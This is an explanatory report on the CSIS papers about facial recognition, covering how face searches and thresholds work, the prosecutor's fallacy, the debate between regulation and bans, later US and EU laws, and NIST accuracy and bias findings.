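# The CSIS series on facial recognition technology, 2020–2021

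## The CSIS papers and the technology they describe

Facial recognition software compares two images of faces and scores how similar they are. It unlocks phones, checks travelers at airports, and lets police search a database of mugshots for an unknown suspect. In the United States, the police searches drew much of the controversy. By July 2021, activists had won bans on government use in at least 20 municipalities, including San Francisco and Boston, according to testimony to Congress for a coalition of civil rights groups that wanted police use stopped (Lee 2021, *Statement of Bertram Lee, Counsel for Media and Technology*). Congress had set no rules for police searches.

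The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, published six papers on facial recognition between April 2020 and September 2021. William Crumpler, then a research assistant, wrote the two 2020 papers. James Andrew Lewis, a senior vice president of CSIS and director of its Strategic Technologies Program, wrote one of the 2021 papers alone and the other three with Crumpler, who had left CSIS by the time the last came out. The papers explain how the software works, predict that its errors and demographic bias will keep shrinking, and recommend that Congress set national rules in place of bans and a patchwork of local laws.

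### The six papers

- CSIS's *How Accurate are Facial Recognition Systems* (Crumpler, April 2020) separates accuracy in ideal conditions from accuracy in the field, and shows how far a system's settings change its results.
- CSIS's *The Problem of Bias in Facial Recognition* (Crumpler, 1 May 2020) traces uneven error rates largely to the images used in training, and adds a problem that better software cannot cure: Black men are over-represented in the mugshot databases that police search.
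- CSIS's *Questions about Facial Recognition* (Lewis and Crumpler, 3 February 2021) takes public worries one at a time, from false arrests to airports and protests, and calls for federal privacy law.
- CSIS's *How Does Facial Recognition Work?* (Lewis and Crumpler, 10 June 2021) is a primer on the mechanism, with a warning about how people misread the scores.
- CSIS's *Regulating Facial Recognition Technology* (Lewis, 2021, some time before the September report that it announces) ranks uses by how strictly the law should control them, with police use at the top.
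- CSIS's *Facial Recognition Technology: Responsible Use Principles and the Legislative Landscape* (Lewis and Crumpler, 29 September 2021) lists principles for legislation and surveys the laws and bills of the time.

### Who paid, and what that shows

CSIS prints a notice with its papers that it "does not take specific policy positions" and that the views are the authors' own. Readers sometimes attribute those views to CSIS anyway. In February 2021, the trade news site Biometric Update reported in *Dear President Biden* that CSIS had concluded that rules were preferable to a ban, although that conclusion was Lewis and Crumpler's.

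The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) supported three of the 2021 papers: the February report, the June primer and the September report. NEC Corporation of America also supported the September report. The two 2020 posts and Lewis's solo commentary name no funder.

Both funders have a stake in the subject. Customs and Border Protection, which is part of DHS, compares live photographs of travelers with a gallery of stored ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. NEC sells the software, and its algorithm led the 2014 tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that measures the accuracy of algorithms submitted by vendors. DHS is also NEC's customer. After DHS released its AI inventory for 2025, Biometric Update reported that Mobile Fortify, the facial recognition app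 of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, another DHS agency, uses NEC's technology.

This is a reason to check the papers, though it doesn't show that any particular sentence in them is false. The error rates they cite come mostly from NIST, and anyone can look them up. The papers' judgments are harder to check, and they sometimes favor the funders' interests. The September 2021 CSIS report calls Customs and Border Protection's use of the technology at entry points "a success story worth heeding." It also recommends that agencies refresh their algorithms often, which would benefit a company that sells them.

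Comparing the papers that name a funder with those that do not gives a rough test of influence. The February 2021 CSIS report repeats much of what Crumpler wrote about bias in May 2020, but its answer on racial bias omits the warning about over-represented groups in police databases, and it predicts that the differences in accuracy "will disappear as the technology improves." DHS money could explain these changes, but the influence of Lewis, who became a co-author at the same point, could explain them just as easily. In *Facial Recognition and Fear*, a 2019 CSIS commentary that names no funder, Lewis had already written that the technology was becoming more accurate and less biased without any need for policy intervention. The DHS-supported papers also recommend measures that a law enforcement agency would not obviously want, such as telling defendants when police used a face search and requiring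 court approval for some uses.

DHS funding also doesn't reliably indicate whether a publication supports or criticizes the technology. DHS and the FBI paid for *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Its technical chapter explains how the technology works in more detail than any of the CSIS posts.

### How a face search works

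Suppose a detective wants to identify someone in a still from a shop's security camera. The still is called the probe, and the database of known faces, here a set of mugshots, is called the gallery. The steps below follow the National Academies chapter.

The software first detects the face in the still, may rotate and center it, and shrinks it to a square, typically between 112 and 256 pixels on a side. Skin pores and single hairs are no longer visible at that size. Human examiners prefer much larger images because a mole that appears in only one of two photographs can rule a person out.

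A neural network, a many-layered calculation, then turns the square into a list of numbers called the template. Developers train the network on photographs of anywhere from tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, aiming for templates that score as similar when they come from two photographs of one person, whatever the lighting, angle or age, and as dissimilar when they come from different people. Crumpler's April 2020 post gives a somewhat dated description of this step, in which the software isolates features such as the distance between parts of the face. That description fits Woodrow Bledsoe's 1960s system, which compared 20 distances between landmarks that people had located by hand. Vendors largely abandoned hand-designed features after 2014, when researchers at Facebook showed how well a trained network could perform, and a modern template has no entry for the width of the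 nose. The June 2021 CSIS primer correctly describes filters that the computer itself generates through deep learning.

The police agency has already made a template for every mugshot in its gallery. The software compares the probe's template with each of these and produces a similarity score for each pair, often from 0 to 1. Two photographs of a face are never identical, so the software can only report how alike they are, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a match.

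MITRE (2021), a primer for policymakers by volunteers from the federal identity community, explains that the system's administrator sets the threshold. The software reports gallery faces that score above it. Many police systems instead return a ranked list of candidates, whatever their scores. The New York Police Department's system has produced 200 or more candidates for one probe, at most one of whom can be the person pictured.

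A human reviewer then looks through the candidates and picks one or none. Police departments that follow their own policies treat the result as an investigative lead and require other evidence before making an arrest. The information displayed with the candidates can sway the reviewer's choice. A group of cognitive scientists, forensic psychologists and legal scholars warned in *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, a submission to the UK Parliament, that showing match scores to operators can lead to confident misidentifications.

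The detective's search is an example of identification, or one-to-many matching (1:N). Verification, or one-to-one matching (1:1), is what a phone does when it checks whether the face in front of it is its owner's. Both work the same way up to the comparison, but verification is much easier because the person usually cooperates and faces the camera, and because the software makes only one comparison, so it has only one chance to confuse two people. Suppose the chance of a false positive in any single comparison is one in a million. A phone thief would almost never get in, but a search of a million mugshots for someone who is not among them would turn up at least one false positive about 63% of the time, if the comparisons were independent. Identification therefore needs a far stricter threshold than verification to give the same protection against false positives.

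Some systems have features of both types. The border service's traveler check is one-to-many because it searches a gallery, but its purpose is to confirm that travelers are the people named in their documents. When it finds no match, an official checks the documents by hand.

### The threshold trade-off

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both requires better software or better photographs.

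The April 2020 CSIS post describes a NIST test of a set of algorithms on photographs "from the wild," in which people may be turned away from the camera or partly hidden. The algorithms missed the right person 4.7% of the time on average with no threshold, but the miss rate rose to 35% with a strict one. In roughly 30% of the searches, then, the software had found the right person but reported nothing because the match scored below the threshold.

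Crumpler drew a sensible rule from this. Where no human checks the result and a mistake could do serious harm, the threshold should be strict, and the operator should accept that the software will miss some matches. Where the software only produces a list for a person to review, operators usually relax the threshold. The rule relies heavily on the reviewer and assumes that operators choose their settings deliberately. That assumption was at issue in the dispute over the American Civil Liberties Union's 2018 test of Amazon's software.

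### The prosecutor's fallacy

A system that produces a false positive in only 1% of searches for people who are not in the gallery can still be wrong in far more than 1% of the matches it reports. Concluding from the 1% rate that a reported match is 99% likely to be right is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. The June 2021 primer says this fallacy leads people to give similarity scores undue authority. The name comes from the courtroom, where a prosecutor might argue that because an innocent person would rarely match the evidence, a person who matches is rarely innocent.

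What separates them is how often the person sought is in the gallery at all. Call that share *p*, the miss rate *m*, and the false positive rate per search *f*. Assume for simplicity that when the person is in the gallery, the software reports either that person or nobody. Then

share of reported matches that are right = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

With the same software and threshold, the share of reported matches that are right depends on how often the person sought is in the gallery. In 1,000 searches with a miss rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%, if the person is in the gallery half the time, the software finds 475 of the 500 who are there and wrongly reports matches for 5 of the 500 who are not. Of the 480 reported matches, 475 are right, or about 99%. If the person is in the gallery in only one search in fifty, the software finds 19 of the 20 who are there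 and produces about 10 false positives from the other 980 searches. Only 19 of about 29 matches are then right, or 66%. If the person were present in one search in 96, half of the matches would be wrong.

The table also includes a stricter threshold, assumed to cut false positives to 0.1% and raise misses to 15%. All the rates are illustrative.

| Threshold | Person is in the gallery in | Right matches | Wrong matches | Misses | Share of matches that are right |
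|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | half of searches | 475 | 5 | 25 | 99% |
| Looser | 1 search in 50 | 19 | about 10 | 1 | 66% |
| Stricter | half of searches | 425 | 0.5 | 75 | 99.9% |
| Stricter | 1 search in 50 | 17 | about 1 | 3 | 95% |

When the person is usually in the gallery, the stricter threshold loses 50 correct matches to avoid four or five wrong ones. When the person rarely is, it loses two correct matches to avoid about nine wrong ones. The right threshold therefore depends on *p*, the probability that the person is in the gallery. A detective with a blurry still of a stranger has little way of knowing *p*, which depends on whether the stranger has been arrested before or whether the agency also searches driver's license photographs.

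Crumpler's April 2020 post probably commits this fallacy. It describes the strict threshold in the NIST example as requiring the algorithm to be "99% certain of its finding." But NIST reports such results at a fixed false positive rate, and a correction note on the same post refers to one NIST figure at a rate of 0.01. The threshold was most likely one at which 1% of searches for people not in the database still produced a match. As the table shows, that can leave a third of the matches wrong. The 2020 post also called the scores "confidence scores", while the 2021 primer uses the safer term "similarity scores."

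### Recognition and characterization

Face search software tries to identify the person in an image, while facial characterization, also known as facial analysis, assigns a gender, age, emotion or other trait to a single face. A shop can use characterization to count the men and women who come in without identifying anyone. According to the February 2021 CSIS report, cameras in China can alert police when the software classifies a passerby as Uighur.

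Lewis and Crumpler rely heavily on this distinction, arguing in their September 2021 report that much of the criticism of facial recognition is really about characterization. They are right about one famous result. The 2018 study by researchers from MIT and Microsoft that found error rates of almost 35% for dark-skinned women tested software that classifies gender, not face matching. But the distinction does not fully answer the complaint about bias, since the May 2020 CSIS post itself reports that NIST found demographic differences in most of the recognition algorithms it tested.

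Critics of the technology define the term differently. Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Recognition Technologies*, a primer funded by the MacArthur Foundation, use "facial recognition technologies" for any tool that answers one of three questions: whether an image contains a face, what kind of face it is, and whose it is. They agree that researchers reserve "face recognition" in the strict sense for the question of identity. The dispute is therefore mainly about what the umbrella term should cover, rather than what each kind of software does.

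The technical case for separating facial recognition from facial analysis is fairly strong. NIST split its testing program along this line in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). In practice, though, the two overlap. Some systems that verify identity also estimate age or gender, and a template made only for matching can reveal a person's sex, according to the National Academies.

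The Congressional Research Service finds no universally accepted definition of facial recognition, and recent bills in Congress define it differently. The No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2025 would include software that infers emotion, while another House bill, H.R. 3782, would restrict the term to systems that identify a person or verify an identity. A ban on facial recognition would therefore cover a lobby camera that only infers moods under the housing bill's definition, but not under the one in H.R. 3782.

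## Rules or a ban: the two positions

Lewis and Crumpler wanted Congress to permit facial recognition within limits that varied by use. Opposing civil rights groups wanted police, and in some cases all of government, to stop using it. Neither side defended the situation in 2021, when police ran searches without federal rules. They disagreed about whether rules could contain the technology, and about what police should be allowed to do until Congress wrote some.

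### The nine principles

The September 2021 CSIS report offers Congress nine principles for civilian use. Its second half surveys laws and bills and shows how some states had already written similar ideas into law.

- Permissible use: Legislation would specify the lawful uses, with different rules for checking an identity, investigating a crime and watching a public place. Utah already limited police searches to felonies and violent crimes.
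- Transparency: Agencies would tell the public how they use the technology, for instance through annual reports. Lewis and Crumpler see "no domestic use case where transparency cannot be required." Washington State made agencies publish a report on each system at least 90 days before deploying it.
- Consent and authorization: The public would consent mainly through its elected legislators, with courts checking the result. Some uses would also need a warrant, as criminal searches did in Massachusetts. Others would need the agreement of the person scanned, which a shopper could give simply by entering a store that discloses its cameras.
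- Data retention: The law would fix when an organization may store an image and for how long, and would forbid reusing it for a new purpose without consent or transparency.
- Autonomous use: Software could confirm identities without a human decision, at a border or for federal benefits, if people could opt out and appeal. Police would have to investigate further before relying on a match.
- Redress and remedy: Agencies would correct errors quickly through an administrative appeal, as they learned to do with no-fly lists, and courts would remain the last resort.
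- Oversight and auditing: Each level of government that authorizes the technology would need an oversight body. Many systems would need a privacy assessment before deployment and regularly afterwards, and auditors would publish accuracy figures.
- Algorithmic review: Agencies would disclose which algorithm they use and how accurate it is, and would update it often. Congress might set minimum accuracy levels for sensitive uses, based on NIST's latest tests.
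- Training data: Developers who collect faces to train software would need to be open about it and obtain consent.

Some of these would change police work a good deal. At least 31 states let police search driver's license photographs or request a search, according to New America's *Civil Rights Concerns Regarding Law Enforcement Use of Face Recognition Technology* (2021), a statement by about 40 advocacy groups. The retention principle would at least require those states to tell drivers about the searches.

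Other principles leave the hardest choices to legislators. Lewis and Crumpler write that rules can clarify when police need a warrant, but they don't say when police should need one. A state could require a warrant for every search, or only for live surveillance, and claim to follow the report either way.

### Lewis's three tiers

In the 2021 CSIS commentary that preceded the report, Lewis sorts the rules by who is using the software. Police would face the strictest rules: prior approval for programs, oversight, openness about use, limits on reusing the data, human review and a right to redress. Other government agencies would face lighter rules, but they too would have to be transparent, define acceptable secondary uses and correct their errors. Lewis ties commercial use to better privacy law and suggests that companies may need fuller rules in public spaces than on their own premises.

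Lewis models the police tier on the law governing government access to communications data. The Constitution permits reasonable searches, subject to law and oversight, and forbids unreasonable ones, and Lewis wants the same balance for facial recognition. But American law protects some kinds of communications data much more than others. To listen to a call, police must show a judge probable cause and explain why ordinary methods have failed or probably would. To record the numbers a phone dials, they need only certify that the information is relevant to an investigation. Lewis doesn't say which standard suits a search of mugshots. The first version of a Maryland bill in the CSIS survey borrowed the stricter standard for ongoing surveillance, allowing it only for offenses serious enough to justify a wiretap.

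The principles exclude defense and intelligence use, on the grounds that existing guidelines govern it and protect Americans. That keeps the report to a manageable size but leaves a gap wherever agencies share images. For example, a retention limit on a police database does little to restrict how long an intelligence agency keeps its copy of an image.

### What supporters of a ban would ban

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants to end all government use of facial recognition, including at airports. But it opposes a ban on private use, partly because such a ban would have outlawed the research that exposed bias in the software. EFF would instead require companies to get written consent before making a template of anyone's face, and would let people sue violators, as a 2008 Illinois law does. When Portland, Oregon, banned both city use and private use in places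 open to the public, EFF supported only the ban on city use.

The coalition behind the 2021 statement asked only for a ban or moratorium on law enforcement use. A bill that Democrats in Congress reintroduced in September 2026 would stop federal agencies from using facial recognition and put financial pressure on states and cities to do the same.

| | Police searches | Other government use, such as airport checks | Private use |
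|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS report | Strict rules | Lighter rules, with opt-outs | Rules tied to privacy law |
| New America statement | Ban or moratorium | No proposal | No proposal |
| EFF | Ban | Ban | Opt-in consent |
| 2026 moratorium bill | Federal ban, pressure on states | Federal ban, pressure on states | No ban |

### The case for a ban

Only one of the coalition's six concerns is mainly about the software making mistakes. The other five would remain even if the software were perfect. Police would still use it most on communities they already target, track people persistently, deter protest, withhold information about its use from defendants, and search faces that people never agreed to share.

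The argument about tracking is that facial recognition makes it cheaper. Police used to need a team of officers to follow one person around a city, which limited how many people they could follow. A city that already has cameras can add software that identifies faces, and following a thousand people then costs little more than following one. Lee told Congress in July 2021 that governments could track everyone's public movements and associations "merely with the push of a button." More accurate software makes this easier. The coalition compares this tracking to the phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain seven days of such records.

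The coalition has better evidence that police use face searches against protesters than that they track whole populations. In 2015, Baltimore police used facial recognition to find people with outstanding warrants in crowds protesting the police killing of Freddie Gray, and arrested them on the spot. Police in Washington, New York and Miami used it to identify protesters in 2020. The coalition could cite only pilot projects in major cities as evidence of continuous tracking. The tracking argument therefore supports a ban on live identification, and on tracing someone through stored footage, more directly than it supports a ban on looking up one suspected shoplifter.

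In the shoplifter's case, the coalition argues that police use face searches unequally. One police department found that it used them on communities of color at up to 2.5 times their share of the population. Better software wouldn't change that. But the coalition also says that police use every tool unequally, so it needs a further reason to ban this one in particular.

EFF argued in a 2023 appeal, republished by Naked Capitalism as *Now Is the Time for a Federal Ban on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2023), that government use of the technology "cannot be effectively regulated", even with strict rules and perfect accuracy. The coalition notes that many agencies adopted it in secret and that prosecutors often conceal its use. Writing for EFF, Guariglia (2025) added in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that officers routinely ignore the rule that a match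 is only a lead. Stored face images can also leak, and people can't change their faces as they would a password. Thieves took the images of about 184,000 travelers from a Customs and Border Protection contractor.

A ban is easier to police than a set of rules, since any search breaks it. Under rules, an auditor has to work out why an officer ran each search and what the officer did with the result. Secrecy is a problem for both approaches, though, because a department that hides its searches from an auditor could also hide them from a court enforcing a ban. As a fallback, EFF (2020) urged legislators who would not pass an all-out ban to adopt specific technical and legal limits.

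### From Crumpler's warning to "small" risks

The argument that accurate systems are dangerous also appears in the CSIS series. In the May 2020 post, Crumpler predicted that the main risks would increasingly come from "instances where the technology works exactly as it is meant to." Crumpler reasoned that better software would attract more operators and that policymakers should prepare for where the technology was heading. Lee's testimony for a ban quoted the same post's passage on the over-representation of Black men in mugshot databases.

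Sixteen months later, Lewis and Crumpler judged that "the risks of use are small" once people stop confusing facial recognition with facial characterization. The distinction doesn't support that conclusion. It answers complaints about software that guesses gender, but has no bearing on whether police will use accurate face matching to follow people or identify protesters.

Lewis and Crumpler may have meant only the risk of misidentification. The nine principles address some of Crumpler's concerns from 2020 by recommending warrants for some uses and limits on reusing images, which the two probably would not have recommended if they thought the danger was trivial. Even on that reading, the report's overall judgment plays down the risk that Crumpler had put first.

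### Testing the arguments against bans

Lewis and Crumpler call blocking all facial recognition "unachievable", because stopping its development would mean stopping the development of AI. They are almost certainly right, but this argument doesn't apply to a ban on only police or government use. A city can forbid its police to use facial recognition while residents still use it to unlock their phones. The report's argument from consumer demand explicitly excludes law enforcement, and its survey found 19 municipalities that had banned government use.

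A better version of the argument is that local bans have gaps. Lee conceded that states and cities are "largely powerless" over the FBI and other federal agencies. Some local bans also let police use results that another agency sends them, unless they requested the search. These gaps are a good reason to act nationally, but they support a national moratorium as much as national rules.

Lewis also compares bans on facial recognition to banning cars in order to prevent accidents. The comparison treats the harm as accidental, whereas the coalition mostly fears what police will do on purpose. Lewis adds that driving without any traffic rules would be dangerous. Since Congress had set no rules for police searches, that point could justify barring police from using the technology until it did. The bans in Vermont and Virginia worked roughly this way, lasting until the legislature expressly authorized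 the technology. Lewis's police tier also requires prior approval. Lewis and supporters of a moratorium are therefore closer than the rhetoric suggests. The main difference is that, if legislators do nothing, police keep searching under Lewis's approach but stop under a moratorium. EFF is further from Lewis because it doubts that any rules would be enough.

The Capitol riot of January 6, 2021 is a more relevant example, because it concerns policing. Lewis argues that without facial recognition many of the rioters would have escaped punishment, and the September report calls it an "irreplaceable tool." Investigators also had public tips, phone records and the rioters' own posts, and neither paper gives the number of people they could have identified only through facial recognition, so "useful" would be a safer word. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias,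 and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that New York police made 2,878 arrests resulting from facial recognition in their first five years of using it. That figure doesn't show how many arrests they would have made anyway, but a ban on police use would probably leave some crimes unsolved. The riot also illustrates the coalition's fear, since the same software can identify peaceful marchers.

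The convenience of facial recognition at airports is an argument against EFF's proposal and the federal moratorium, which both cover government checks there. It is not an argument against a ban on police searches, and Virginia's ban exempted commercial airports. Lewis contrasts a 15-second check with a 30-minute wait but gives no source for either figure. The September report says that travelers should be able to opt out without penalty by choosing to wait in line. EFF, writing about private companies, considers a longer line a penalty. At the US border, the choice also depends on citizenship. The Federation reports that citizens may opt in to a face scan and that the government deletes their photographs after 12 hours. Non-citizens must take part, and the government keeps their photographs for 75 years.

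Finally, Lewis and Crumpler warn that a patchwork of local laws slows innovation and raises costs, though the report gives no estimate of the cost. Their example is a doorbell with facial recognition that its maker can sell in most states but not in one. The patchwork is a real problem for a product with a national market, but it matters much less for a police department, which works under one set of local rules. The coalition, by contrast, insists that any federal law leave state and local bans in place.

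### The laws in 2021

By September 2021, Lewis and Crumpler counted bans on government use of facial recognition in two states (Vermont and Virginia) and 19 municipalities. Seven more states were considering bans. Three states and nine local governments had passed laws to regulate government use instead. California, New Hampshire and Oregon had narrower bans on using the technology with police body cameras. Only Portland and Baltimore had banned commercial use, and Baltimore's law was stricter because it was not limited to places open to the public.

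The count makes the bans look a little broader than they were. Virginia's ban applied to local and campus police but not to the State Police, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*.

### What became of them

Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) reported that Virginia's legislature voted to lift its ban in March 2022, eight months after it took effect. The replacement resembled the CSIS principles. It listed 14 authorized uses, prohibited real-time tracking of people in public, required annual public reports and made unauthorized searches a misdemeanor. The software had to find the right person at least 98% of the time in a relevant NIST test, with minimal differences between demographic groups. The Security Industry Association welcomed the law in *U.S. States and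 Cities Rethinking Bans, Setting Rules for Law Enforcement Use* (2022) as part of a wider retreat from bans. The association is a trade group with an interest in that outcome, but Virginia's vote did show that a legislature could reverse a ban quickly.

The legislature also set the rules to expire on July 1, 2026, and the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a training document for police and prosecutors, lists the law among those expiring that year. For campus police, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* then restores the 2021 text, which forbids them to buy or deploy the technology unless a statute expressly authorizes it. The 2022 law had also replaced the ban on local police use of the technology, so that ban presumably returned too.

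The 2021 ban never covered the State Police. Their section of the Code of Virginia, *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses; Department to establish a State Police Model*, has the same end date and no replacement text. Unless the legislature has acted, local officers in Virginia now face a ban, while state troopers are subject to neither a ban nor the 2022 rules.

Baltimore's ban was due to expire on December 31, 2022 unless the city council extended it for five years. It probably lapsed, since the only ban on private use mentioned in the Federation's 2026 report is Portland's, although the report's list may be incomplete. California's three-year body-camera moratorium ran out at the start of 2023. The police bans in San Francisco and Boston were still in force in 2026, according to the Federation.

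States that have legislated since 2021 have mostly chosen rules. In 2022, Alabama barred arrests based on a match alone. Maryland now limits police searches to specific serious crimes and requires notice to defense lawyers, and Montana and Utah require warrants. These laws follow the CSIS principles in substance, but they also add to the patchwork of laws that Lewis and Crumpler wanted Congress to prevent.

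Congress has passed neither national rules nor a ban. Democrats first introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act in 2020 and have reintroduced it several times, most recently in September 2026, as IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) reported. It would bar federal agencies from identifying people by face, voice, gait or other permanent physical traits until Congress passed a law allowing it. Courts could not admit information that an agency gathered in violation of the act, and the people affected could sue. States and cities would need similar moratoriums to receive certain federal grants, but could still write their own laws. A narrower bill, described in the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026), would ban use by the two main immigration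 enforcement agencies and require the deletion of data already collected.

The European Union has chosen a partial ban. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited police from identifying people in real time in public places, except for listed purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. Even for those purposes, police normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

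## Accuracy and bias: what the papers claimed and what tests show

Crumpler and Lewis prefer rules to bans partly because they expect the software's error rates, and the differences in those rates between demographic groups, to keep shrinking. Later NIST tests support the forecast about error rates well, but the forecast about demographic differences only in part.

### The fall from 4.1% to 0.08%

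In the April 2020 CSIS post, Crumpler reported that the best algorithm's error rate had fallen from 4.1% in 2014 to 0.08%. Both figures come from NIST tests that searched 1.6 million mugshots for people who were among them and counted a miss whenever the software ranked someone else first. A search for a person who has never been arrested also produces a top-ranked mugshot, always of the wrong person, but these figures exclude such searches. The 0.08% therefore does not measure false positives.

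The two figures imply a 51-fold improvement. Crumpler had first cited a 27-fold improvement, which NIST measured with a threshold that limited false positives to one in every 100 searches for people outside the gallery. According to a correction note, the 27-fold figure was accurate, but Crumpler considered the ranking measure more indicative. The change nearly doubled the apparent improvement. The ranking measure is a reasonable choice for police searches in which a person reviews the candidates whatever their scores, but it suits unattended systems less well.

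The comparison also mixes two sets of photographs. According to *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, a NIST report by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), 4.1% was the miss rate of an algorithm that NEC submitted in October 2013. NIST tested it on an older set that was easier than the 2018 set named in Crumpler's footnote, so the comparison probably understates the progress. When the same researchers repeated the 2014 test exactly with algorithms from 2018, the best miss rate fell from 4.1% to 0.23%, an 18-fold improvement. With a threshold that allowed one false positive per 1,000 searches, it fell from 9.7% to 1.6%, a sixfold improvement.

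Accuracy has kept improving, as Crumpler forecast. According to the Federation of American Scientists, errors in NIST's mugshot searches fell by another factor of five between 2020 and 2025. In 2025, the best system missed about one person in 2,000, at a threshold that produced a false positive in about one search in 300.

These results are for good photographs, usually taken with an attendant present and the person facing the camera. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020) described the best mugshot results as "close to perfect recognition" but rejected the conclusion that frontal face recognition was a solved problem. Many vendors' algorithms were far less accurate, and only the best algorithms did well on poor-quality or old photographs.

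### Harder photographs

Crumpler acknowledged this gap, noting that one leading algorithm's miss rate rose from 0.1% on mugshots to 9.3% on photographs "in the wild." That algorithm, made by NEC, was an unusually bad case. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a related NEC algorithm missed 8.8% of people in press and amateur photographs, while seven competitors missed between 3.3% and 5.1%. Yet the NEC algorithm had tied for the lowest miss rate on mugshots, so a buyer who chose it for that score could have ended up with the worst of the eight for these photographs.

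The same NIST comparison explains why the miss rate Crumpler reported rose from 4.7% to 35% under a strict threshold. The table gives the average miss rates of the eight algorithms.

| Photographs | Right person not ranked first | Right person missed when false positives are limited to 1 in 100 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Webcam images | 1.9% | 6.0% |
| "Wild" photographs | 4.7% | 35% |

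In a poor photograph, even the right person gets a fairly low score, so a threshold high enough to exclude strangers often excludes the right person too. This happens much less often with mugshots, because the right person usually scores well above the strangers.

The table also shows that Crumpler's phrase "99% certain" referred to a threshold NIST set to give a 1% false positive rate, so the post does contain the prosecutor's fallacy.

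Identifying people in video was harder still. Crumpler cited a 2017 NIST evaluation in which the best algorithm identified 94.4% of passengers at an airport boarding gate. At a sports venue, a leading algorithm identified 87% of people from one camera position and 36% from another. The median algorithm identified 40% from the first position. The February 2021 CSIS report describes 36% to 87% as the range for "the algorithms being tested", but Crumpler's footnotes from 2020 show that both figures came from the same algorithm, so the difference was due to camera placement alone.

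Those video results are old, and current software would probably do better, but difficult conditions still raise error rates sharply. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best system for mugshots misses about one person in 30 when it compares kiosk photographs with a gallery of visa photographs, compared with about one in 500 under better conditions. A kiosk photograph is much easier to match than a typical security camera still.

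Algorithms also miss more people when the mugshots are older, particularly with a strict threshold, but the size of the increase depends on the vendor. When NIST allowed one false positive per 1,000 searches, a Microsoft algorithm missed 2.7% of people whose photographs were up to two years apart and 25.9% of those whose photographs were 14 to 18 years apart. An NEC algorithm's miss rate rose only from 0.7% to 2.7%.

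### The ACLU's test of Amazon's software

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition, to compare photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots. The software matched 28 members, about 5%, with other people's mugshots. A disproportionate share of the 28 were people of color. The ACLU concluded that the technology was not accurate enough to deploy without a serious risk of abuse.

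Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, which Amazon said was far too low for police work. Amazon's recommended threshold was 95% according to the April 2020 CSIS post, but 99% according to the Federation of American Scientists. Amazon also suggested that the ACLU's gallery might have contained a disproportionate number of people of color, which would have produced more false matches for members of color. The ACLU answered that software inaccurate at its default setting was dangerous, especially when Amazon gave users so little guidance.

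The ACLU had a good point about defaults. In 2019 the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, an Amazon customer, said it did not set or use thresholds. Amazon was probably right that a stricter threshold would have removed most of the false matches, though Crumpler cites no repeat of the test to confirm this.

The 5% figure estimates how often the software reports a match for someone who is not in the gallery, since the members presumably had no mugshots there and any match was therefore wrong. It does not measure how often a reported match is wrong in police work. The figure also rises with the size of the gallery. At the same threshold, and if the comparisons were independent, a gallery of 500,000 mugshots would have produced a false match for roughly two-thirds of the members.

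Crumpler argued that criticism based only on false matches misrepresents the risk, because investigators expect to discard most of the candidates they receive. That is true when a search always returns a list, and it makes the ACLU's figure less alarming in those cases. But it also means that Amazon's recommended threshold would offer no protection in a department that ignores thresholds.

### What NIST found about bias in 2019

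Crumpler's May 2020 post on bias relies mainly on *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). The NIST researchers ran 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

False positive rates varied most between groups, often by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. In the application photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In American mugshots, they were highest for American Indians and were also elevated for Black and Asian people. Women had between two and five times as many false positives as men in one-to-one comparisons, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults.

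These differences arise because most systems apply one threshold to everyone. If an algorithm gives higher scores to photos of two different West African women than to photos of two different Eastern European men, more of the women's pairs will cross the threshold. The researchers criticized academic studies that adjust the threshold for each group, because this hides the difference an operator would see.

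Miss rates usually differed between groups by less than a factor of three, and image quality could change which groups had higher rates. Black people had the lowest miss rates in mugshots, which police take under standardized conditions. In border photographs, which were of poorer quality, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher miss rates.

Crumpler concluded from the study that more accurate algorithms had smaller demographic differences and that some had no discernible bias "whatsoever." The second conclusion needs a qualification. Grother and colleagues found no detectable differences in false positives for some one-to-many algorithms, including ones from NEC and Idemia, but they did not report that any algorithm was free of every demographic difference. Other one-to-many algorithms had higher false positive rates for Black women in searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots,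 according to NIST's summary, which Price (2019) reproduced in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*.

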